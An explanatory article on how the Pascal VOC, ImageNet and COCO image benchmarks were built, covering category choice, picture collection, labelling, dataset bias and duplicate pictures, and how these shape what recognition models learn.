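# Open image benchmark datasets: how Pascal VOC, ImageNet and COCO were built and grew, and how training data shapes what a model recognises

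## What an image benchmark is and how Pascal VOC, ImageNet and COCO began

Pascal VOC (Visual Object Classes), ImageNet and COCO (Common Objects in Context) are open collections of labelled photographs. Since 2005, researchers in computer vision, the study of how computers extract information from images, have trained their systems on such collections and compared the results. A collection becomes a benchmark when it comes with a task and a scoring rule that stay the same for everybody, so that different groups can run their models on the same images and see whose does better. A model learns to recognise dogs from the photographs of dogs that people chose to take, collect and label, so the choices of the people who build a dataset affect what the model can and cannot recognise.

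### How a model learns from labelled pictures

In an example photograph, a woman stands on a pavement holding a bicycle. Two dogs sit at her feet, one partly in front of the other, and a parked car extends past the left edge of the frame. A computer stores the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A recognition model is a long formula that turns those numbers into a score for each category, such as "dog", "car" or "sheep". The formula also contains adjustable numbers, often many millions, which start with arbitrary values.

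Training gives the formula's adjustable numbers useful values. A program runs the photograph through the formula, compares the scores with the labels a person has attached to the picture (dog: yes, sheep: no) and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have brought the scores closer to the labels. It repeats this for every picture, usually going through the whole collection many times, and nobody has to write down what a dog looks like. Neural networks learn this way; other methods adjust differently but depend on labelled examples just as much. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. *Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge Results* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2005) described the first Pascal VOC competition as fundamentally a supervised learning problem.

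A model with millions of adjustable numbers can do very well on its training pictures by, in effect, memorising them, so dataset builders keep some pictures back. They usually divide the pictures into a training set, a validation set for tuning choices such as the model's size and how long to train it, and a test set for the final score. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, lists 2,501 training, 2,510 validation and 4,952 test pictures for the 2007 edition of VOC.

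A model trains on neither the validation pictures nor the test pictures, but the two sets need to be separate because choosing the best of several versions by test score inflates that score. Suppose a group tries twenty versions of a model on a test set of 1,000 pictures, and each version would get 70% of pictures right in the long run. Chance moves each measured score by about 1.4 percentage points (one standard deviation, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000)). If the twenty scores vary independently, the best will be near 72.7% on average, so a group that reports only that one gains almost three points by luck. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same pictures, which makes the gain smaller but doesn't remove it. The VOC organisers released the test labels during the 2005 competition, and some entrants tried a number of settings on the test set and reported the best result. In later editions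 the organisers withheld the labels until the competition was over, and they have kept those from 2008 to 2012 secret since. COCO's builders do not publish their test labels either.

Test pictures can leak into training in a less obvious way. If the photographer took five shots of the woman and her dogs, and three landed in the training set and two in the test set, a good score on those two would be weak evidence of how the model handles new pictures. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, removed near-duplicates and grouped pictures by photographer and date before dividing them up. Even a clean division only measures performance on more pictures of the same sort. For that reason, the 2005 VOC organisers provided two test sets, one from the same sources as the training pictures and another collected afresh, which they expected to be harder.

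### Classification, detection and segmentation

Classification means naming what a picture shows. In VOC, the model must output, for each of twenty categories, its confidence that the picture contains at least one example. For the street photograph, the right answers are yes to person, bicycle, dog and car, and no to the other sixteen. ImageNet's builders gave each picture a single category. They might have labelled the same photograph with the breed of the dog in front and not recorded the woman, the bicycle or the car. A model that output "bicycle" would then not match the label, even though the picture contains a bicycle.

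In detection, the model must also locate every instance by drawing a bounding box around it, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the visible part of the object. This photograph needs five boxes, two of them for dogs, and the car's box stops at the edge of the photograph. Boxes are quick to draw but imprecise. A box fits a bus seen from the side quite well but, as Everingham and colleagues point out, fits a person with outstretched arms badly. Much of the box around the bicycle would contain pavement.

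Segmentation labels individual pixels, and the word covers two tasks. In semantic segmentation, the VOC task, the model gives each pixel a category or "background", so the two overlapping dogs come out as one patch of "dog". VOC's annotators outlined the dogs separately, but the scoring ignored the distinction, according to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the project by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues. In instance segmentation, the COCO task, the model has to produce a separate mask, or set of pixels, for each dog.

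The more detailed labels contain the information in the simpler ones. Anyone with a mask for each object can compute the boxes, as COCO's builders did for their own detection tests, and anyone with the boxes can list the categories present. During the VOC years, some people concluded that only detection mattered and classification was hardly relevant. The organisers thought this "rather extreme" because a classifier can pick out the pictures worth a closer look, so the slower detector need only work on those.

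Few people now train a model for a new purpose from random starting values. They first train it on a large general dataset, which is called pretraining, and then on a smaller one made for the task, which is called fine-tuning. For example, 300 photographs of three breeds of sheep are far too few for a large model to learn about edges, fur, legs and grass from scratch. A model pretrained on a million varied photographs has already learned most of that, so it needs the 300 only to learn the difference between the breeds. ImageNet has often been used for pretraining, and VOC or COCO for fine-tuning.

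### What existed before

All three projects had predecessors. Caltech 101, a collection from the mid-2000s with 101 categories, was in wide use. Fei-Fei Li, who later started ImageNet, and Pietro Perona, later one of COCO's founders, had both helped to make it. Each picture contains one object, with little clutter around it and little variation in pose, and its makers had aligned the pictures by hand so that objects of a category looked more alike. Caltech 256 followed in 2007 with more categories and more variety in the size and position of the objects, but still mostly one object per picture. The Caltech sets were meant to test how well a model can tell many categories apart after seeing only a few examples of each, an aim that Everingham and colleagues call complementary to Pascal VOC's.

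LabelMe, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consisted of ordinary, cluttered photographs in which anyone could outline objects through a web page. But volunteers labelled only the objects they chose. If a volunteer outlines a woman and only one of the two dogs beside her, a detector that finds both dogs gets a false alarm for the second, and there is no way to tell this from a real mistake. Such pictures are fine for training but can't be used to measure how often a detector is wrong.

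80 Million Tiny Images had the advantage of size. Its makers searched for every word in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English, on image search engines and saved the results as pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. *ImageNet*, the 2009 paper by Deng, Dong and colleagues that introduced Li's dataset, put the average in Tiny Images at 1,000 pictures per WordNet entry, of which perhaps 10 to 25% showed the thing in question.

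They also tested whether errors in the raw search results affected recognition. For each test picture, drawn from sixteen kinds of animal in Caltech 256, a program found the 100 most similar pictures in ImageNet's mammal section and counted their labels to choose a category. It did worse with raw search results shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, as in Tiny Images, than with pictures that people had checked, and this comparison is fair. A more elaborate method that used the detail in full-size pictures did much better again, even with only 100 pictures per category. Because both the method and the resolution changed, that result doesn't show how much the extra pixels helped.

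### Who started the three projects

VOC grew out of PASCAL (Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning), a European research network. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists 56 participants, with a coordinator in Southampton. The network's stated goal was better interfaces between people and machines, and machine vision was one of several fields it covered. It also had a programme of challenges. Its contract ran from December 2003 to February 2008, according to LRI's *PASCAL*, a page by one of the partner laboratories. A successor network, PASCAL2, funded the later editions of VOC. Mark Everingham, whom his colleagues call the key member of the VOC project, worked on it until his death in 2012, the year of the last competition.

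The first edition was small, with four categories (motorbikes, bicycles, people and cars) and twelve participants. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, a set of 2008 slides by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, lists 2,232 pictures containing 2,871 labelled objects. Most of the pictures came from existing datasets. The organisers set two competitions. One let entrants train on anything except the test pictures, to show how well anybody could do at the time. The other limited them to the supplied training pictures, to show which method was best, since nobody could then win by having more data.

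ImageNet began because Fei-Fei Li thought datasets of this size were far too small. She came to Princeton as an assistant professor in January 2007 and got an office next to Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, describes how Li used WordNet's structure, and the "Net" in its name, for a collection that would give each kind of object about a thousand checked pictures. She reasoned that a child sees a great many examples before it can recognise things at a glance, and that a vision system would need them too. Li told Caltech, where she had been a graduate student, that she was working on object recognition, which she called "the Holy Grail problem of computer vision". Kai Li, a senior colleague who worked on computer systems, supported her, and his student Jia Deng became lead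 author of the 2009 ImageNet paper.

In her memoir *The Worlds I See*, Li recalls two years "on the knife-edge of our finances", as quoted in a Chinese reader's review, *李飞飞的移民史和 ImageNet 的诞生史* (roughly, "Li Fei-Fei's immigration story and the birth of ImageNet"). The 2009 paper acknowledges a grant from the US National Science Foundation and research money from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo, but doesn't give the amounts. The field's main conference accepted the paper as a poster, not a talk, which Li counts as the project's most consequential setback. Olga Russakovsky, who joined as a graduate student, remembers that "most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting".

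Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* goes further and casts Li as one of three visionaries who carried on despite widespread criticism. There is probably much truth in that, but these accounts were written after the work had succeeded, several of them by people who had a part in it. The 2009 paper is more modest. Deng and colleagues hoped to provide a training resource and a benchmark, but they opened with the problem of indexing, retrieving and organising the huge number of pictures on the internet. They also planned to collect about 50 million pictures within two years, but the collection stopped growing at a little over 14 million.

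To get colleagues to use the dataset, Li's team started a yearly competition in 2010, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). According to ImageNet's official page, one motive was to compare progress over a wider variety of objects, making use of a "quite expensive labeling effort". In 2012 the winner was a neural network, a method most of the field had abandoned. Li and Deng had moved to Stanford by then. By 2014, more than fifty institutions had taken part, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The competition uses only part of the full collection, and researchers who write that they trained a model "on ImageNet" often mean that part.

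In 2014, COCO's founders, Lin and colleagues, argued that recognition systems coped fairly well with what they called iconic views and badly with objects in the background, half hidden or surrounded by clutter. An iconic view shows an object unobstructed in the middle of a tidy photograph, like the side-on bicycles at the top of a web search for "bike". The founders wanted everyday scenes in which a model would have to use the surroundings to work out what a small or obscure object is. By their count, a COCO picture contains 7.7 labelled objects on average, against 3.0 in ImageNet's detection pictures and 2.3 in VOC. The ten founders worked at universities and at Microsoft and Facebook. Microsoft paid for all the crowd work, more than 70,000 hours of small labelling tasks that people did for pay through an online marketplace.

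*Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is the source for COCO's later size in the table. The other figures come from the creators of the three datasets.

| Dataset | First size | Later size | Categories | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 2,232 pictures (2005) | 11,540 training and validation pictures (2012) | 4, later 20 | Box for every instance; masks for some pictures |
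| ImageNet | 3.2 million pictures (2009) | Over 14 million pictures | 5,247, later about 22,000 | One category per picture; boxes for some pictures |
| COCO | 164,062 pictures (2014) | About 330,000 pictures, over 200,000 of them labelled | 80 | Mask for each instance; five captions per picture |

The VOC figure for 2012 excludes the test set, which is about the same size. COCO's object count was 2.5 million labelled instances in 91 categories in the 2014 paper, but the later count is 1.5 million in 80. Part of the gap may come from the eleven categories that the founders left without masks in the first release, including hats, shoes and eyeglasses, which they dropped because there were too many of them.

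## Choosing the categories

A dataset's builders need a list of categories before anyone can search for pictures or label them. The list also determines what counts as an error. VOC has a category for sofas but not for lamps, so an annotator labelling a living room that contains both draws a box around the sofa only, and a detector trained on the picture learns to treat the lamp as background.

The VOC organisers chose their classes by hand, partly for how difficult the classes were. The ImageNet team took its classes from a dictionary, and the COCO team chose its classes by vote.

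### Where the lists came from

The organisers added buses, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep to VOC's original four classes in 2006. In 2007 they doubled the list to twenty with aeroplanes, birds, boats, bottles, chairs, dining tables, potted plants, sofas, trains and TV monitors. Everingham and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree with branches for vehicles, animals, household objects and people. Models had to recognise a wider range of things when the organisers added a branch, and make finer distinctions when they added a class to an existing one.

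Some of the added classes were meant to be hard to recognise. Cats and dogs look alike, and animals in general lack parts as distinctive as a car's wheels. People define a chair by what it is for, so chairs come in many shapes, and in ordinary photographs something usually hides part of them. The organisers also hoped that related classes would encourage methods that reuse what they learn from one class on another, since bus wheels look much like car wheels.

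ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which groups words with the same meaning into synonym sets, or synsets. "Car" and "automobile" share a synset, while "bank" belongs to one synset as the side of a river and to another as a financial institution. WordNet also records which things are kinds of other things. A husky is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a canine, and so on up to mammal. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets, and Deng and colleagues set out to illustrate most of them. They began with twelve branches, including birds, vehicles, tools, fruit and geological formations. The mammal branch alone had 1,170 synsets, and ImageNet offered pictures of 147 categories of dog.

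Using WordNet spared ImageNet's builders thousands of decisions about which categories to include and kept different senses of a word apart. But WordNet's compilers wanted to describe English, and many English nouns make poor labels for photographs. Its nouns for kinds of people later caused particular problems for ImageNet.

The yearly competition, ILSVRC, required a shorter list that stayed fixed while the rest of ImageNet grew. In 2010 the organisers drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand until they had 1,000. They also required that no synset on the list be an ancestor of another. If "dog" and "husky" were both there, a picture of a husky would have two right answers, but each picture has only one recorded label. Because the list contains many dog breeds, it can't contain "dog", so there is no correct label for a mongrel.

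The ImageNet challenge's list of 1,000 categories changed twice. In 2011 the organisers changed 321 categories when they introduced a task in which models also had to locate the object. They removed some, such as "New Zealand beach", because it is hard to say where a beach begins and ends in a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, bringing the total to 120 breeds, to test whether models could make fine distinctions. Russakovsky and colleagues count 639 categories that were used in all five competitions from 2010 to 2014. The winning scores of 2010 and 2012 are therefore based on somewhat different lists.

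ILSVRC's detection task, which began in 2013, needed a different list because many of the 1,000 classification categories were unsuitable for finding objects in cluttered scenes. The organisers first removed categories whose objects filled more than half the picture on average, such as T-shirts and manhole covers. They then removed others by hand, including hay, barbershops and ponchos. They merged the remaining 494 into 200 broader categories, so that all the species of bird became "bird". They kept as many of VOC's twenty classes as they could.

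To choose COCO's categories, Lin and colleagues combined the VOC classes with frequently used words for visible objects, and asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name everything they could see indoors and outdoors. This produced 272 candidates, including "jetpack" and "animal crackers", which later ranked near the bottom. The researchers then scored each candidate from 1 to 5, based on how common it was, how useful for practical applications and how different from the others.

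Besides considering the vote, the founders balanced the number of categories for animals, vehicles, furniture and so on, and removed categories for which they would struggle to find 5,000 instances. They kept every VOC class so that researchers could compare results on VOC and COCO. The final 91 categories include "giraffe" but not "face", "hand" or "wheel", which scored higher. All three are parts of other objects on the list, and the founders thought that labels for parts would be useful to add later.

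### Broad or fine, common or rare

People tend to name things at a middle level of detail, which psychologists call the basic level. They usually call a sparrow a bird, for example, rather than a sparrow or a vertebrate. COCO's founders chose categories close to this level because a category like "dog" is easy to label and to find in large numbers. ImageNet also covers the levels above and below. This makes it better for training a model that has to tell breeds apart, but its pictures are harder to check, since most of the people checking them can't tell a Burmese cat from a Siamese.

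ImageNet's 200 detection categories are a compromise between broad and fine lists. The organisers reasoned that a detector could find dogs first and a separate classifier could then name the breed. This seems sensible, because finding a dog and recognising a Norfolk terrier require different training pictures. Finer lists also create disputes that broad ones avoid. The VOC organisers noted that the choice between "van" and "truck" is often subjective, and that a list containing "hatchback", "car" and "vehicle" would need a scoring rule that gives some credit for a correct but vague answer.

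Long lists are also hard for people to remember. When VOC went from ten classes to twenty, annotators made many more mistakes because they forgot which objects to label. The problem is much worse with 1,000 names. Russakovsky's team had two people do the classification task, choosing up to five names per picture. The one who had practised on only 100 pictures got 12% wrong, and in nearly half of those cases had not noticed that the right name was on the list. The other, who had practised on 500, got 5.1% wrong, and about a quarter of those errors had the same cause. Dataset builders with a long list should therefore ask annotators about one category, or one small group of categories, at a time.

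Dataset builders also have to decide whether to let common categories dominate. In the 2007 edition of VOC, annotators labelled 9,218 people and only 421 dining tables, because people mostly share photographs of other people. Towards the end of the labelling, the organisers told annotators to discard any picture that didn't contain one of the scarce classes, such as sheep. Everingham and colleagues warn that the class frequencies in VOC therefore don't represent those on Flickr, the photo-sharing site the pictures came from. ILSVRC is much more even, with 732 to 1,300 training pictures per category and exactly 50 validation pictures for each. In COCO, which had a target minimum but no maximum, 82 of the 91 categories passed 5,000 instances, and people made up nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 objects with masks in the first training and validation sets.

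Balancing the number of images across categories gives a rare category enough examples for training and enough test pictures for a meaningful score. But a model trained on a balanced dataset learns misleading frequencies for the categories. VOC's original imbalance is probably closer to what a camera would record on a city street, where people far outnumber sheep.

The categories in VOC and COCO are also limited to things, meaning countable objects, and leave out what researchers call "stuff", such as grass, sky and road. A dataset with a separate mask for every instance can hardly include stuff, since nobody can count the instances of grass in a field. The line is not always clear, because a person standing nearby is a thing but a distant crowd is closer to a texture. The VOC organisers left out pictures in which they couldn't decide between the two. COCO's founders accepted that leaving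 out stuff had a drawback, because the surroundings often help to identify an object. For example, a grey blob on a road is more likely to be a car than a sheep.

### How bad categories come to light

Some categories are hard to fill with pictures. About 20% of the WordNet synsets in the first version of ImageNet had very few. For some, such as "vespertilian bat", there were few pictures on the web. Others were hard to illustrate because of their definition, such as "two-year-old horse", since a photograph doesn't show a horse's age. Votes help to distinguish the two problems. ImageNet's builders asked several people whether each picture showed the synset, and for some synsets no picture won a majority. The builders had collected more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average, so they thought it unlikely that they had just missed the good ones.

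Some categories have plenty of pictures, but annotators disagree about what belongs in them. "Potted plant" was among the hardest VOC classes to label consistently. The ILSVRC organisers, who relied on crowd workers, replaced it with the narrower "flower pot". This made the labels more reliable, but a score for flower pots doesn't measure how well a model recognises potted plants.

COCO's creators ran into further problems when drawing masks, and released masks for only 80 of their 91 categories. They left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them. Blenders and hair brushes were too rare, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous and difficult to label. They also left out "plate" and "desk" because workers confused plates with bowls and desks with dining tables. They chose to keep "dining table" over "desk" because it was a VOC class and had to stay.

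Even with "desk" dropped, workers have to decide whether a table with a laptop and a plate on it is a dining table. If they decide it isn't, a detector's report of a dining table there counts as a false positive. ILSVRC's 1,000 categories include both "desk" and "dining table". They also include "sunglass" and "sunglasses", one of several pairs that even careful labellers can't reliably tell apart.

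### What happens to an object that is not on the list

The full ImageNet has pictures of giraffes, but "giraffe" is not among the 1,000 competition categories. A classifier trained on those 1,000 will still label a photograph of a giraffe as one of them, often with high confidence.

To see why, suppose a model can output only three labels and gives the giraffe a score of 2 for "zebra", 1 for "Arabian camel" and 0 for "impala". Most classifiers turn such scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. The powers here are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the model assigns 67% confidence to zebra, 24% to camel and 9% to impala.

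The percentages must add up to 100, so none is left over for "something else". "67% zebra" means only that zebra matched better than the other names on the list, not that it matched well. If all three scores were five points lower, at −3, −4 and −5, the percentages would be the same.

VOC treats each of its twenty classes as a separate yes-or-no question, so a model doesn't have to pick one of them, and a good model can give a picture of a giraffe low confidence for all twenty. It still can't output "giraffe" unless someone collects and labels pictures of giraffes and retrains it on them.

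### Category names as text

This limit was a main reason for building CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two parts, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts on large batches of pairs, so that each picture's numbers move closer to those of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch.

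To classify a picture, the user types in category names, and CLIP scores each name by how close its numbers are to the picture's. Adding a category takes one more name and no further training. If the user adds "giraffe" to the example above and it scores 4, the other scores stay the same, but giraffe gets 83% of the confidence and zebra drops to 11%. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, CLIP was right 76.2% of the time without having trained on any of the competition's 1.28 million labelled pictures. That matched ResNet-50, a well-known network that had trained on them.

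Using plain text for category names brings back a problem that WordNet had solved. ImageNet has two categories named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and CLIP can't distinguish them from the name alone. Extra words help, so for a dataset of pets, where "boxer" could also mean an athlete, Radford and colleagues added "a type of pet" to each name. They still needed a list to gather their training pairs, though a far longer one than earlier datasets had used. It had 500,000 search terms, including common words from Wikipedia and every WordNet synset not already covered, and they took at most 20,000 pairs for each term to keep the collection roughly balanced.

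The model must still choose one of the typed names. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, ran CLIP and five similar models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures twice, once with all 1,000 names and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second run was therefore wrong, and low confidence was a poor guide to these errors. With a confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers from the first run, only 46 to 58% of the accepted answers from both runs were correct, depending on the model. The test is harsh because the object was missing from the list in half of the trials. Where such objects are rare, the share of wrong answers would be smaller.

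Listing every word in the dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. When Miller and colleagues added related WordNet entries to the 1,000 names, accuracy fell, since each extra name is another chance to be wrong. They also added nonsense words such as "braxl" to catch pictures that matched nothing else. For one model, adding 2,500 of these words more than halved the errors on pictures whose correct name was missing from the list, but accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

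Newer models also accept text for more detailed tasks. Given a short phrase, Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) outlines the matching objects in pictures and videos. It doesn't support complex descriptions, and its model card recommends fine-tuning it for specialised subjects. Multimodal language models take both pictures and text and answer in words, so they can name a giraffe without being given a list of categories.

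Researchers who test these models on ImageNet often reintroduce its list of 1,000 class names. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gave GPT-4o and two other models the full list, with the instruction "If uncertain, guess the most likely class." *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) also includes a test without a list, in which the model can give any answer. However, a program then converts the answer to the nearest of the 1,000 names for scoring, so "giraffe", which is not on the list, would be converted to the name of something else.

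## Collecting the pictures

Most of the pictures in all three datasets came from the web. Those in VOC (from 2007) and COCO came from Flickr, and those in ImageNet came from several search engines. Searching for a category by name returns many pictures that don't show the object, and in most of the rest the object is large and centred. Annotators can remove the wrong pictures later, but they can't add the cluttered street scenes that the search missed, so the choice of search terms has a lasting effect on a dataset.

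### Random draws from Flickr

The 2006 edition of VOC included pictures that Microsoft researchers in Cambridge had taken to show particular kinds of object, so the objects tended to be large, well lit and central. For 2007, Everingham and colleagues wanted photographs that nobody had taken or selected for recognition research, and they used a program to choose them.

The Pascal VOC organisers first listed words they associated with each of the twenty classes. The list for cows included "heifer", "moo", "milking" and "farm". A program picked a word at random, searched Flickr for 100,000 matching photographs and downloaded one at random. It repeated this until it had 500,000 photographs, which took a few hours on one computer.

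Some of the Flickr search keywords named places, such as "living room" and "town centre". A photograph tagged "town centre" may well contain cars and pedestrians that are not its main subject. The variety is easiest to see in the "person" class, which more or less meant "pedestrian" in earlier datasets but in the 2007 pictures includes people riding horses and sitting on buses. The organisers also searched Flickr without keywords and found mostly pictures of people at parties who had not agreed to appear in a dataset.

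After removing duplicates, the organisers showed annotators pictures from the pool in random order. The annotators looked at 44,269 and kept 9,963, or about 23%. They discarded a picture if it contained none of the twenty classes, or if they couldn't label everything in it with confidence. The second rule keeps the labels accurate, but it probably makes VOC a little easier than Flickr as a whole, since dark, blurred and crowded pictures are the hardest to label.

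Sheep and buses remained scarce, either because Flickr users hadn't tagged them or because there were few photographs of them. The annotators searched for more at the end of the labelling, but this was slow. In later years the VOC organisers paid crowd workers to mark which classes each picture contained, and used the answers to assemble a balanced set before their own annotators started.

### Ten thousand candidates for every synset

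Nobody could write such word lists by hand for thousands of synsets, so Deng and colleagues generated ImageNet's search terms from WordNet. They wanted 500 to 1,000 good pictures per synset. Only about 10% of search results were correct, so they needed up to 10,000 candidates per synset. A search engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they had to use many different queries for each synset.

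The ImageNet team started with the synonyms in each synset as search queries. If a word from a parent synset also appeared in WordNet's definition, they added it to the query. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian using WordNets in those languages. Three phrases in five languages make fifteen queries. At 1,000 results each, these could bring in 15,000 pictures from one search engine, many of them repeats. The team then removed duplicates within each synset, which left an average of more than 10,000 candidates in each.

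To check that the pictures were varied, Deng and colleagues averaged all the pictures of a synset into one. If every elephant stands in the middle facing left, the average still looks like an elephant, but if the elephants differ in position and pose, it is a grey blur. A blur compresses into a smaller file, so a smaller file is a rough sign of more variety. For elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses, ImageNet's average pictures had smaller file sizes than Caltech 101's.

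Being more varied than Caltech 101 is easy, because that dataset's pictures were aligned by hand. ImageNet scored about the same as Caltech 256, which is more varied than Caltech 101. The measure also doesn't show whether pictures are iconic, since pictures of large elephants in slightly different places and poses average to a blur too.

### Why searches return iconic pictures

Psychologists have run experiments to find out which angle people prefer to see an object from. Mezuman and Weiss (2012), in *Learning About Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, searched the web for the objects from those experiments and worked out by hand which view was most common in the results. The most common view was the one people had preferred in the laboratory.

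Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, distinguish two causes that probably both contribute. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to photograph an object in similar ways. Selection bias arises when dataset builders favour certain kinds of picture, for instance by using keyword searches. Someone who photographs a dog usually fills the frame with it and captions the picture "dog", but someone who photographs a street with a dog in it is more likely to caption it with the street's name, so a search for "dog" will miss that picture.

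Lin and colleagues got around this for COCO by searching for two categories at once. A search for "dog + car" found many more non-iconic pictures than a search for "dog", and the pictures usually contained several other categories. COCO's 91 categories make 4,095 possible pairs. The team also combined categories with 40 kinds of scene, half of them indoors, from the SUN scene dataset.

Searching by scene alone would have produced pictures with even more objects. SUN, which was collected this way, has over 17 labelled objects and areas of "stuff" per picture. But its builders had little control over which objects appeared, and they ended up with 16,080 windows and only 179 aeroplanes. COCO's founders wanted thousands of examples of each category, so they kept the category names in the search.

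Crowd workers then looked at the candidates in grids of 128 and removed those that were iconic or didn't match the search. Lin and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions mattered a great deal, and they included examples of iconic and non-iconic pictures. For categories that rarely appear with others, they searched for the category name alone and relied on the workers' filtering. They also took at most five photographs by the same photographer within a short time, to limit repeated pictures of the same subject. This process produced 328,000 pictures.

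For the detection task in ImageNet's competition, Russakovsky and colleagues searched Flickr for scenes such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo" and for pairs such as "tiger lion". These searches supplied 23% of the validation and test pictures. The other 77% came from the older single-object pictures, after removing those in which the object filled more than half the frame. The training set had none of the new scenes until 2014, so in 2013 entrants trained their models on a different mixture of pictures from the one used to test them.

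### How crowded the pictures are

Lin and colleagues compared the numbers of objects and categories per picture. For ImageNet, they used the validation pictures from the detection task.

| | Pascal VOC | ImageNet (detection) | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled objects per picture | 2.3 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Categories per picture | Under 2 | Under 2 | 3.5 |
| Pictures with only one category | Over 60% | Over 60% | 10% |

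Russakovsky and colleagues counted 2.8 objects per picture for ImageNet and 2.7 for VOC, so the exact figures depend on the edition and how objects are counted. COCO has more than twice as many objects per picture by either count.

COCO has more labelled objects per picture than VOC partly because its list of categories is longer. In a photograph of a kitchen, VOC's annotators would label the chairs, the table and the bottles, while COCO's would also label the cups, the forks and the refrigerator. COCO's lead over ImageNet must come mainly from the choice of pictures, because ImageNet's detection task has 200 categories, more than twice as many as COCO.

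Objects in ImageNet's classification pictures are also large. In an average category, the labelled object covers 35.8% of the picture, compared with 24.1% in VOC. COCO's objects are smaller on average than those in VOC or in ImageNet's detection pictures.

### How collection bias comes to light

The 2007 edition of VOC contains too many Christmas trees because the organisers collected the pictures in January 2007 and Flickr listed the most recent matches first. If people were adding 5,000 photographs a day tagged "family", the 100,000 matches that the program requested would cover only the last 20 days, so on 14 January it could choose only from photographs added since Christmas Day. If only 30,000 photographs were tagged "milking", the program could choose from all of them, whatever their date. The bias was therefore strongest for the most common words. For 2008 the organisers added a random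 date to each query, which removed the advantage of recent photographs.

Some biases are harder to notice than a surplus of Christmas trees. Torralba and Efros looked for them by training a classifier to guess which dataset a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each of twelve datasets, including VOC and ImageNet. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and it was still improving as they added training pictures.

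Some of this was expected, since the datasets had different aims and some contained more city scenes than others. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from the pictures in five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars that were easiest to classify showed how the datasets differed. Caltech 101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and VOC had cars from unusual angles. The test can't show which dataset is closest to the cars people see on the street, because that would require comparing the datasets with an unbiased sample of the world.

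A team can follow the same procedure twice and still collect different kinds of picture. The organisers of ImageNet's competition collected the validation and test pictures by the same method as the training pictures, but up to three years later. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the "canoe" category contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation pictures for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a model that had learned to recognise this building could score 68% on planetariums. COCO's limit on pictures per photographer might not have prevented this, since many people photograph a well-known building.

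### Near duplicates

The same photograph often appears on many websites, cropped, resized or with text added. A program that looks only for identical pixels misses these copies and similar shots from one photo session. The VOC organisers used a method that also caught copies with different compression or small changes in colour. ImageNet's builders removed duplicates within each synset, so a picture found in searches for two synsets could end up in both.

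Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures have an exact copy in the training set, always with a different label. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports 831 copies in the training set, and also shows crops of validation pictures and shots from the same photo session.

These copies lower scores because their labels conflict. When Kisel and colleagues left out the 797 pictures, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. The accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, rose from 84.61% to 85.27%. It follows that EfficientNetV2 matched the recorded label on only about 27% of the 797 pictures and OpenCLIP on about 44%, although EfficientNetV2 was more accurate overall. EfficientNetV2 probably did worse on these pictures because it had been trained on the same ones with the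 other label and had partly memorised it.

Duplicates across the training and validation sets inflate scores when their labels match. Kisel and colleagues found only 269 ImageNet validation pictures with a near duplicate in the training set, mostly with the same label, and leaving them out made almost no difference to accuracy.

The problem is larger in CIFAR-100, a popular benchmark of tiny pictures in 100 categories, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images. Barz and Denzler (*Do we train on test data?*, 2019) trained a small network to describe each picture as a list of numbers, and used it to find the most similar training picture for each test picture. One of them then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after twenty pairs in a row in which the two pictures were clearly different. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 891 had a duplicate or a very similar picture in the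 training set.

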